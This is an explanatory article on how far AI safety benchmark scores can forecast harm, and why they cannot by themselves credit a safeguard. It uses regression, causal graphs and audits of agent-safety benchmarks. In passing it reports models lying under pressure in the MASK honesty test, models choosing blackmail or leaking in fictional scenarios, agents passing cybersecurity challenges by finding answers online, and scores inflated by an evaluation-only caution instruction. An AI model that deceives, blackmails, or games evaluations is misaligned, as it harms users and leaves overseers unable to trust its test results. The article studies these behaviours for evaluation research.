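# Prediction and causation in AI safety evaluations: what a benchmark score can forecast and what it cannot credit to a safeguard

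## What is the difference between forecasting harm and showing what reduced it?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed rule for grading the results. Developers run an AI model through it to find out how often the model does something it should not, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting a customer's files without permission. The benchmark score summarizes the results. A safeguard is any change meant to make the system safer, such as extra training, cleaner training data, a classifier (a second program) that blocks dangerous replies, or a rule in the product. Companies, buyers and regulators use benchmark scores to predict how a model will behave after release and to judge whether a safeguard works, but evidence that is good for one purpose can be worthless for the other.

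A hypothetical company tests its new chatbot on 2,000 difficult prompts and counts 40 bad answers, or 2 percent. The previous version gave 80 bad answers, or 4 percent, and the company added a round of safety training between the two versions. It now announces that "this model will fail about 5 times per 100,000 turns" (a turn is one user message plus the model's reply) and that "our safety training halved failures".

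The forecast is far below 2,000 in 100,000, which is what 2 percent would give, because benchmark prompts are much nastier than ordinary traffic. Suppose the company found that each of its earlier models failed in live use at about one four-hundredth of its benchmark rate. Then 2 percent on the test becomes 0.005 percent in use, or 5 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't involve safety training. The forecast depends on the same ratio holding for the new model, which the company can check by counting failures for a few months after release.

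That count does not support the claim that training "halved" bad outputs, because the claim compares the new model with the same model without the safety training, and the company never built that model. The company can only use the old version for comparison, and that version may differ in many other ways. Statisticians use "counterfactual" for the outcome under the option not taken, which here is how the new model would have behaved without the safety training. So the forecast is a predictive claim about what behaviour to expect given the score, while the claim about training is a causal claim about how behaviour would differ with and without the safeguard, all else equal. Neither claim shows whether fewer bad outputs mean less harm to people, because both are only about outputs.

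Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sorted the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. On their scheme, "40 out of 2,000" is only a description, and turning it into a forecast takes further work. One method, from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), is to multiply the failure rate for each kind of prompt by how common that kind is in real use. Refusal rates of 0.9 on both sexual content and violent extremism look equally good on a benchmark, but after this step the expected exposure to harmful content differed by an order of magnitude between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Forecasts can also fail, though for different reasons than causal claims do.

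### Two uses of regression

Regression is the standard tool for both forecasting harm and showing what reduced it, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. A regression fits a formula to data. With one input, the formula is Y = a + bX + error, where Y is the outcome, X is the input (the "predictor"), and a and b are the numbers that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The invented company could enter one row for each of thirty earlier models, with hours of safety training as X and the failure rate in live use as Y. The coefficient b would then be the average difference in failure rate between models whose safety training differed by one hour.

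*Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis* (Allison, 2014) distinguishes two uses of regression. In a prediction study, the goal is a formula that predicts an outcome Y well, and there is no need to interpret the coefficients. A causal analysis uses the coefficient of a variable X to estimate whether X affects Y and by how much. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) draws nearly the same distinction, between predictive and explanatory modelling, and follows it through every stage of a study from data collection to reporting. Regression software produces the same table for either use, but how much a given flaw in the analysis matters depends on which use the analyst has in mind.

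**Omitted variables.** Suppose companies that do more safety training also run stricter output filters, and the dataset has no column for filters. Let Z be the strictness of the filter and let the true relation be Y = a + bX + cZ + error. A regression of Y on X alone then gives a slope that settles, as data accumulate, at

b + c · Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

where Cov(X, Z) measures how far training and filters rise together and Var(X) how much training varies. The added term is the filter's work, credited to the training. For causal analysis without an experiment, Allison ranks this as the most important threat. Shmueli has a medical example: a regression of doctor visits on health insurance goes wrong without a measure of true health, since people in poor health may be more likely to insure themselves. A forecaster can live with the same omission. If heavy training usually comes with strict filters,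 hours of training are a decent guide to failures, and the missing column matters only because it might sharpen the guess.

**R-squared** is the share of the variation in Y that the formula accounts for, from 0 to 1. Suppose the mix of users causes most of the variation in a chatbot's failure rate and safety training accounts for 3 percent. A researcher with enough data can still estimate the effect of training precisely, because a large sample makes up for a low R-squared when the aim is to estimate an effect. But a forecast with an R-squared of 0.03 is barely better than always guessing the average, and Allison notes that no sample size will fix this. Analysts usually compute R-squared on the same data they used to fit the formula, which makes the formula look better than it is, so Shmueli wants predictive power measured on cases the analyst held back. She also warns that a high R-squared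 indicates association but doesn't establish causation.

**Correlated predictors.** If the company always ships safety training together with a new system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user writes to it), no regression can separate their effects. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a regression estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that predictor's effect. A forecaster may still predict better by setting that coefficient to zero, even though zero is probably wrong, because this removes a lot of noise.

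Shmueli uses a standard decomposition to explain why a wrong formula can win. The expected squared error of a prediction is

Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

where Var(Y) is the noise that no formula could remove, the bias comes from using the wrong formula, and Var(f̂) comes from estimating the formula on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling concentrates on the bias. Predictive modelling tries to shrink the total, and will accept some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate.

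**Measurement error.** Suppose the benchmark is short, so that a model's score moves by a point or two from run to run. In a causal regression, noise in the predictor biases the coefficient, usually towards zero when there is only one predictor. In a forecast, noise makes the score less informative, but the coefficient needs no repair. The next model's score will come from the same short test, and a formula fitted to noisy scores is the right one to apply to noisy scores. Allison doubts that after-the-fact corrections would help a forecaster at all. (A longer, steadier test would be an improvement, but it would need a new formula.)

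Allison concedes that forecasters have some reason to care about causes, since a correct causal model is plausibly more stable over time and across populations than a formula built from whatever variables were available. But he argues that people who need predictions now cannot wait for the causal model.

### What each claim refers to

The two claims have different targets, and it helps to write them down. Let S be the benchmark score and Y the number of failures per 100,000 turns. The forecast is about

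E[Y | S = s]

which is the average of Y among models whose score is s. In the invented case, E[Y | S = 2%] = 5.

The causal claim needs two versions of the outcome. Y(1) is the failure rate with the safeguard and Y(0) is the failure rate without it, for the same model in the same use. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

and if safety training really halved failures, it is 5 − 10 = −5. Nobody ever observes both numbers for one model at one time.

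Predictive and causal questions are easy to confuse in ordinary language. One of Allison's readers described a wage formula fitted to men and women, and asked whether estimating what everyone would earn if all were men is prediction or causation. Allison answered that making the best guess about a given individual is prediction, but asking what would happen if some characteristic changed is causal, with all the difficulties that brings. Similarly, asking what failure rate to expect from a model that has had safety training is a predictive question, while asking what safety training would do to this model's failure rate is a causal one.

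The gap between them has an exact form. Write A = 1 for models that received the safeguard and A = 0 for models that did not. Then

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

The left side is the observable difference between the groups. The first term on the right is the safeguard's effect on the models that got it. The term in curly brackets is the difference that would have existed if neither group had the safeguard. A confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities move together, can make that term large. A model's general capability is one possible confounder.

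More data will not separate the two terms, as Sosa and Betancourt (2026) proved in *Statistics in the Age of AI*. Suppose that in one world, safety training cut the invented company's failures from 10 to 5 per 100,000 turns, while in another, the training did nothing and some other change between versions caused the whole drop. The company observes the same failure rates in both worlds, but the treatment effect is −5 in the first and 0 in the second. Any estimation method receives identical data in both, so it cannot converge on the correct effect in each. A billion more turns would make the two failure rates more precise, but to learn the effect the company needs a different design, outside evidence or a stronger assumption.

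The two claims therefore need different data. To make the forecast, the company needs scores and separately measured failure rates for a fair number of earlier models, and it should set some of those models aside to check the forecast. The score must also be available when the forecast is due. Shmueli adds that messy observational data can be better for forecasting than data from a clean experiment if they more closely resemble the conditions of use.

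For the causal claim, the company needs a comparison in which only the safeguard differs. Random assignment is the best way to get one, since it makes the bracketed difference zero on average. Without randomisation, the analyst has to supply knowledge of what causes what, and Hernán and colleagues give an example of the error that can result when that knowledge is missing. Birthweight is strongly associated with both smoking in pregnancy and infant death, so an automatic procedure will adjust for it. But smoking itself lowers birthweight, and after the adjustment smoking appears to protect low-birthweight babies. Hernán and colleagues argue that no metric computed from observational data can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate in the way that testing on new cases measures the accuracy of a forecast.

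Researchers can use a benchmark to answer causal questions if they build the comparison into it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this with τ-bench Retail, in which an AI agent handles orders for simulated customers by calling software tools. Each time the agent proposed an eligible tool call, the system chose at random, with equal probability, whether to review the call first or run it directly. The agent then carried on, and the researchers recorded whether it completed the task. Because the choice didn't depend on the conversation, a systematic difference in success between reviewed and unreviewed calls reflects the review, assuming that one run does not affect another. The researchers estimated that review helped for several kinds of order handling. In a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, the effect varied across agents and the capabilities under test.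 An ordinary run of either benchmark would show where the agent fails, which is a poor guide to where review would help.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions require only a good forecast, not knowledge of what causes the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two people to show the difference. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

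They put this in one equation. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff. The gain from a small change in the decision is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision at a given level of rain, and evaluating it requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on rain, and estimating it requires causal inference. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the problem is purely one of prediction. For a rain dance, the direct benefit is zero.

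Their real-world example is hip and knee replacement among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months later. The researchers used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to rank patients by predicted risk, and 24 percent of the riskiest tenth in a held-back sample died in that period. They estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at median risk instead would avert about 10,500 futile procedures a year. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would have made the question partly causal.

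Hernán and colleagues are much more sceptical of basing decisions on prediction. A prior hospitalisation predicts death in heart patients, but nobody would try to save lives by no longer hospitalising people. They think a predictive algorithm can reveal that a decision is needed but cannot help to make it. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a forecast is enough when people already know what the action does. In the umbrella case, everyone knows what umbrellas do, and in the surgery case, doctors know that a new hip helps a patient who lives long enough.

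Suppose a bank is choosing between two finished chatbots at the same price. Good forecasts for its own customers put one at 5 failures per 100,000 turns and the other at 8. The bank should choose the first. Like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, it needs only a forecast. It doesn't need to know whether the lower rate came from safety training or cleaner data, because its purchase changes neither model.

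The company that built the better chatbot faces a rain-dance decision, because whether to pay for safety training depends on how many failures the training prevents. Suppose the training costs $2 million a year and the chatbot handles a billion turns a year, with 5 failures per 100,000 turns, or 50,000 failures in total. If the rate would have been 10 per 100,000 without the training, the company prevents 50,000 failures at $40 each, but if it would have been 5 anyway, the training prevents none. The forecast of 5 is correct in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell whether the training works. Even once it knows the training's effect, the company has to forecast how much people will use the chatbot, because usage changes the cost of each prevented failure. If the training halves the failure rate but the chatbot handles only a million turns a year, it prevents 50 failures at $40,000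 each.

### The two claims in the EU's code

Officials often ask for both kinds of evidence at once. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only the most advanced models. It commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm, which is a forecast, and to evaluating how well their safety mitigations work, including under attack, which is a causal question. These evaluations must have "external validity", so that results can stand in for behaviour outside the test, and "internal validity", which a company may show by, for example, controlling for confounding variables. A company could do well on either and badly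 on the other. The nearest thing to a treatment effect is a required comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that evaluators have worked to draw out everything it can do. As worded, that comparison can change both the safeguards and the effort spent on elicitation. Evaluation teams get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they could run the same tests with the same effort on both versions.

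## How can a score predict harm when the safeguard that raised it does nothing?

A safety score can follow failures closely from model to model even though the safeguard that raised it prevents none of them. This happens when the score and the failures share a cause. The likeliest one is general capability, meaning how well a model reasons, follows instructions and knows its facts. An invented market of models shows the mechanism in numbers. Suppose that for every model

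S = C + T + e

Y = 10 − 2C + u

Here C is capability, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the market. S is the score on a safety benchmark, and e is noise in the test, with variance 0.25. Y is the number of failures per 100,000 turns, which stands in for harm, and u is everything else that affects failures, with variance 1. T is 1 if a model has the safeguard and 0 if it doesn't. C, T, e and u are independent of one another.

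Capability reduces failures in this market, perhaps because a more capable model more often notices that a command would delete the wrong folder. The safeguard adds one point to the score but prevents no failures, because T does not appear in the second equation. Such a safeguard could be a round of training on requests worded like the benchmark's, which real users never send.

### One market, four versions

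Among the models that lack the safeguard, scores have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, failure rates have variance 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance of the two is −2. The slope of the regression line is the covariance divided by the variance of the score, −2/1.25 = −1.6. The correlation is strong, at −2/√(1.25 × 5) = −0.8. A buyer who compares two of these models should expect, on average, 1.6 fewer failures from the one that scores a point higher.

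Now a developer switches the safeguard on in one model. The score rises by 1, so the regression line predicts 1.6 fewer failures, but the number of failures stays the same because the safeguard adds no capability. The line was accurate for the models it was fitted to because, among them, each extra point of score came with 0.8 units of extra capability, and each unit prevents two failures.

A useless safeguard is hard to detect in the data even when many models have it, because it only slightly weakens the correlation between scores and failures. If a random half of the market adopts T, the variance of the score rises to 1.5 while the covariance stays at −2, so the correlation goes from −0.80 to −2/√(1.5 × 5) = −0.73. A line fitted to this mixed market predicts 0.67 too few failures for the average model with the safeguard and 0.67 too many for the average model without it. If every model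 adopts the safeguard, T no longer varies and the correlation returns to −0.80.

If the safeguard instead prevents three failures per 100,000 turns, then Y = 10 − 2C − 3T + u. The line fitted to models without the safeguard still predicts only 1.6 fewer failures when a developer switches it on, about half the real benefit. Refitting the line to a market where half the models have the safeguard barely helps. The covariance becomes −2.75 and the slope −1.83, so the forecast rises only to 1.83 fewer failures.

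| Who has the safeguard | True effect on failures | Correlation of score and failures | Forecast change for one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 if useless, −3 if it works | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| A random half | 0 | −0.73 | −1.33 |
| A random half | −3 | −0.83 | −1.83 |
| Everybody | 0 | −0.80 | −1.60 |

An average model in this market fails ten times per 100,000 turns. At that rate, the correlation between score and failures is −0.73 if the safeguard does nothing and −0.83 if it prevents 30% of failures. A study of a few dozen models could not reliably distinguish the two.

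### Where the 1.6 comes from

The slope of −1.6 is an instance of omitted-variable bias, the same error that credited the output filter's work to safety training. Its formula takes two lines to derive. With one predictor, the least-squares slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, shows that this is the best linear predictor whatever the true relation between the variables looks like. Let the true relation be Y = a + bX + cZ + error, where the error is unrelated to X and the analyst has no data on Z. Then

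Cov(X, Y) = b · Var(X) + c · Cov(X, Z)

and dividing by Var(X) gives

slope = b + c · Cov(X, Z)/Var(X)

The second term is the bias. In the invented market, X is the score S and Z is capability C. Raising the score by itself prevents no failures, so b = 0, while c = −2, Cov(S, C) = 1 and Var(S) = 1.25. The slope is therefore 0 + (−2)(1)/1.25 = −1.6, which is entirely bias. A forecaster has no reason to remove it, because in this market the bias is the only information about failures that the score contains.

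The forecast does depend on something nobody recorded. Shalizi simulated an outcome equal to X + Z plus a little noise and regressed it on X alone. The slope was 1.2 when X and Z had a correlation of 0.1, and it fell to 0.79 when he changed the correlation to −0.1. The outcome depended on X and Z in the same way both times, and the scatterplots of X looked almost alike.

A causal graph gives the same result without algebra. It has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the invented market with the useless safeguard, one arrow runs from capability to the score, another from capability to failures, and a third from the safeguard to the score. There is no arrow from the score to failures, since changing a number on a results sheet changes nothing in the model, and there is none from the safeguard to failures. The score and the failures are still connected, by a route that goes backwards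 along one arrow and forwards along another:

S ← C → Y

This is why the score predicts failures. The safeguard and the failures are also connected by a route, T → S ← C → Y, but two arrows on that route point into the score. Statisticians call such a variable a collider, and a route through a collider transmits no association as long as the analyst does not condition on it.

### Which adjustments help

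Analysts usually address confounding by "controlling for" other variables, which means comparing AI models that have the same values of those variables. In a regression, they do this by adding the variables as columns. Whether adding a variable helps depends on its position in the causal graph. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses a series of small graphs to show which variables are good controls and which are bad.

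A common cause of safeguard use and failure rates is a good control. Suppose stronger developers are more likely to use the useless safeguard, so that models with it are on average one unit more capable than models without it. They will then have two fewer failures per 100,000 turns, and anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute the difference to the safeguard. Comparing models of equal capability brings the safeguard's estimated effect back to zero. But nobody observes capability directly, only test results that reflect it. If a quarter of the variance in those results within each group is noise, controlling for them removes three quarters of the difference and leaves half a failure per 100,000 turns wrongly attributed to the safeguard.

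When developers adopt the safeguard at random, there is no such gap, but controlling for capability still makes the estimate more precise. Capability accounts for four fifths of the variance in failures, so controlling for it improves precision about as much as running the experiment with five times as many models.

A mediator is a variable that the safeguard changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Controlling for it is a mistake if the aim is to learn the safeguard's total effect. Suppose the working safeguard prevents its three failures by making the model ask for confirmation before it deletes or sends anything. An analyst who compares only models that ask equally often will find no effect, because the safeguard works by changing how often the model asks. Cinelli and colleagues point out that controlling for a consequence of the mediator also hides part of the effect.

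Controlling for a collider creates an association where none existed. The obvious candidate here is the safety score itself, since it may look only fair to compare models with equal scores. In the market with the useless safeguard, the average failure rate given both score and safeguard is

E[Y | S, T] = 10 − 1.6(S − T) = 10 − 1.6S + 1.6T

so the safeguard appears to cause 1.6 extra failures. If two models have the same score and one of them got a point of it from the safeguard, that one is probably less capable, and the less capable model fails more. With the working safeguard the same adjustment shrinks the estimated benefit from 3 failures to 1.4. Random adoption gives no protection, because the analyst introduces the problem afterwards. A study that looks only at models that cleared a release threshold on the score has a milder form of it.

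Timing doesn't reliably show which variables to control for either. Cinelli and colleagues include a graph in which controlling for a variable that precedes the treatment biases the estimated effect, because the variable shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome. The analyst has to know, or assume, which variables cause which.

### How much capability is in a safety score

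The invented market example is based on the assumptions that a single quantity called capability exists and that it drives the score. The first assumption holds up well for capability tests. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. The median is still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

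*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability in 24 base models, trained only to continue text, and 22 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. For each group, the researchers combined results on 14 capability benchmarks into the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. This sum accounted for 72 percent of the variation among base models and 71 percent among chat models, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used in training was 0.96. The researchers then correlated the sum with safety benchmarks, setting the signs so that a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer.

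For chat models, the correlation between score and capability was 0.80 on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and 0.83 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The invented market in which half the models use the safeguard has a similar correlation of 0.82. For resistance to plain harmful requests on HarmBench, the chat models' correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.24, depending on the type of harm. The correlation was −0.73 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and about −0.87 for WMDP, which is designed so that scores fall as capability rises, because it counts knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks as unsafe.

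Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to describe presenting capability gains as safety progress, and advised researchers to work on benchmarks where scores do not rise automatically as models grow. They warned that the correlations depend on which models and benchmarks are included. The models they analyzed all date from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are out of date, but much of the later work starts from their method.

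Members of the same group followed this advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty that a model cannot pass just by knowing more. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model "believes". They count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is correct. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a developer that reported accuracy as honesty would have got the direction of the trend wrong.

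However, the −0.60 is only a correlation across models from five families, and larger models differ from smaller ones in more than compute. Ren and colleagues conclude that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the correlation cannot establish that causal claim. The same caution applies to the common dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that extracts underlying capabilities from public leaderboard data, sometimes describes capabilities as "causing" scores but acknowledges that its model is purely observational.

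### A trade-off that went away

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to separate safety from capability. They audited four agent-safety benchmarks by running them on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks when a user asks.

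Across the first seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks on AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This apparent trade-off disappeared at 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result is also uncertain, because leaving out a single developer's models moved the correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

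Wang and colleagues then asked whether the safety scores carried information beyond capability. They measured capability with two exam-style tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), removed the part of each safety score's ranking that capability could account for, did the same for an outside outcome, and correlated what was left. One outcome was success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Capability alone had a correlation of +0.60 with it. After the adjustment none of the three safety benchmarks with enough models showed a detectable association. These are the estimates, with 95 percent intervals from resampling whole developers:

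| Safety score | Adjusted correlation with task success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.41 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | −0.28 to +0.62 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | −0.79 to +0.23 |

Intervals this wide are consistent with either no relation or a substantial one. With 18 models, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value were about 0.62 or higher. So the audit doesn't establish whether the safety scores just measure capability.

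The clearest adjusted result was a correlation of +0.72 (interval +0.17 to +0.97) between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation mainly shows that two measures of the same behaviour agree. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 on safety, the interval would have included zero.

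How a benchmark computes its score can affect how strongly that score correlates with general capability. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU, while F1, the benchmark's headline measure, had a correlation of +0.76. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe" with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 percent of its labels are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that.

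AgentHarm has a different problem. It scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA results in the group. It may have refused many tasks or been unable to complete them.

### Twenty models from five developers

Small panels of models are normal in this literature. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. The four benchmarks' rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). That is a good reason not to swap one benchmark for another, but 12 models are too few to show much about how any two of the benchmarks are related.

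Chance explains part of the weakness. If two scores are unrelated, their correlation in a random sample of 20 models will usually fall between about −0.44 and +0.44. For seven models the range is about −0.75 to +0.75, which includes the −0.64 that Wang and colleagues first found. They needed more models rather than more prompts per test, because for most of their benchmarks the two halves of the prompts ranked the models almost identically.

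And the models are not independent draws. Those from one developer share training data, safety methods and often an ancestor. Suppose 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and that two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.7 on each of the two measures. For judging whether the measures are related, the panel is then worth about

20/(1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 8

independent models. If each developer's models were identical on both measures, it would be worth five.

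Real models appear to cluster strongly by developer. When Wang and colleagues expanded their panel to about 40 models and adjusted for capability, the developer's identity still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and over half of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Capability scores also cluster by developer to some extent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates the results of 39 benchmarks well, and calls what is left over "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

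Clustering weakens causal claims even more. A developer that believes in a safeguard tends to put it in all its models, along with its own filters, data and product rules. Twenty models from five developers then reflect only five decisions about the safeguard. If an analyst controls for the developer, there is no variation in the safeguard left to study. Without that control, the developers' other practices could explain any difference between models with and without the safeguard.

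### What else can raise a score

Capability isn't the only thing that moves a safety score without improving safety. The largest study of what these scores have in common is Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, two of whose four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They ran eight safety benchmarks, with more than 5,000 prompts, on 192 models. Item response theory comes from the design of school exams, and it gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, so that

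P(safe answer) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model answers a prompt safely half the time when its ability equals the prompt's difficulty. A prompt with high discrimination sharply separates models just above that level from models just below it. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Then, using the 134 models with complete results, they examined how many underlying factors could reproduce the correlations among the eight benchmarks.

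One factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance and fitted poorly, while three accounted for 77 percent. The researchers called them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless questions that look dangerous. So a developer can raise a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by making it refuse more requests of every kind. If the extra refusals fall on harmless questions, the benchmark average may go up while users get a worse product and no extra protection.

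The study included no capability tests, so it cannot show whether any of the three factors actually measures capability. The truthfulness factor is a plausible candidate, since TruthfulQA helps define it.

One of its experiments closely resembles the invented safeguard. The researchers added an instruction to HarmBench runs telling the model that this was an evaluation and that it should be as cautious as possible. With the instruction on every prompt, the estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 on the scale of θ. Because the instruction is present only during the test, it cannot change how the model behaves afterwards. A check for odd response patterns, such as failing easy prompts and passing hard ones, flagged only 35 percent of these runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a safer one. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84 percent. That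 comparison requires an earlier run that was not manipulated, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection.

Even a single benchmark can mix several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' results on four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, that might measure willingness to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every prompt, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent, so their scores barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench scores, which averaged 67 percent, varied enough to study.

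They hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them from the rest. The best formula with a single refusal ability had an error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). A formula with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Using seven abilities, one for each type of harm, reduced it only slightly further, to 0.255. They also found a few prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal overall refusal ability passed at different rates. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models' ability within each type of request, so models with the same overall score probably had different mixtures of strengths.

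Copyright makes up 100 of the 398 HarmBench prompts. If a model that passes 67 percent of the prompts of each type is given a filter that blocks all copyrighted text, its score rises to about 75 percent, but it is just as likely as before to help with a chemical weapon. The filter does reduce copyright violations, but the eight-point gain is not evidence of general progress against harmful requests.

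### In defence of scores that follow capability

A score tied to capability can be useful. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, says that properties which improve with scale are still worth measuring, and that knowing how a result changes with model size can help predict future risks. In the invented market, the score forecasts failures well because it follows capability. Subtracting capability leaves T + e, which has a correlation of exactly zero with failures when the safeguard is useless. Even when the safeguard prevents three failures, the correlation is only −0.39, against −0.83 for the original score. A benchmark free of capability would therefore be better for studying safeguards but worse for choosing a chatbot.

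A score that predicts harm is useful to a forecaster only if it adds to what they already know. In the invented market, capability correlates with failures at −0.89, more strongly than the safety score does at −0.80. When the safeguard is useless, the safety score is just a noisier measure of capability, so a buyer with a good capability index would gain nothing from it. The benchmark is worth using if it detects differences between equally capable models, and these can be large. In the fictional scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 percent. Across the larger panel, even models with similar exam results behaved very differently.

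A forecaster also needs to know whether capability makes the failure in question more or less common. Greater capability may reduce botched file operations and increase flattery, and a stable negative relation is as useful for forecasting as a stable positive one. In the audit, more capable models did worse in the blackmail scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and the interval for the change included zero. None of these studies counted failures among real users. Testing whether a score forecasts those failures requires live failure rates for models whose scores were known beforehand.

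## How well do test results forecast behaviour after release?

Usually only a model's developer can check a forecast against failure rates in live use. OpenAI published such a check in June 2026 for three successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Its researchers replayed old conversations with each new model and counted the failures. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. But in a preregistered test, the forecasts for the newest model were no better than guessing that the rates would not change, and one was off by a factor of 21.

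The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. In one study it cites, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study it also cites, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The medical study is weaker evidence of a gap, because even a model that is right 99 percent of the time would give 3,000 bad answers in 300,000. Readers would need the rate of bad answers to tell whether the benchmark was a poor forecast.

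The gap between test results and behaviour after release can be wider for agents, which take many steps before anyone grades the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases from published evaluation logs. Some agents passed cybersecurity challenges by finding the answers in online blogs. About half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers. In another case, evaluators underestimated a model by 16 percent because of a scoring bug in one test suite.

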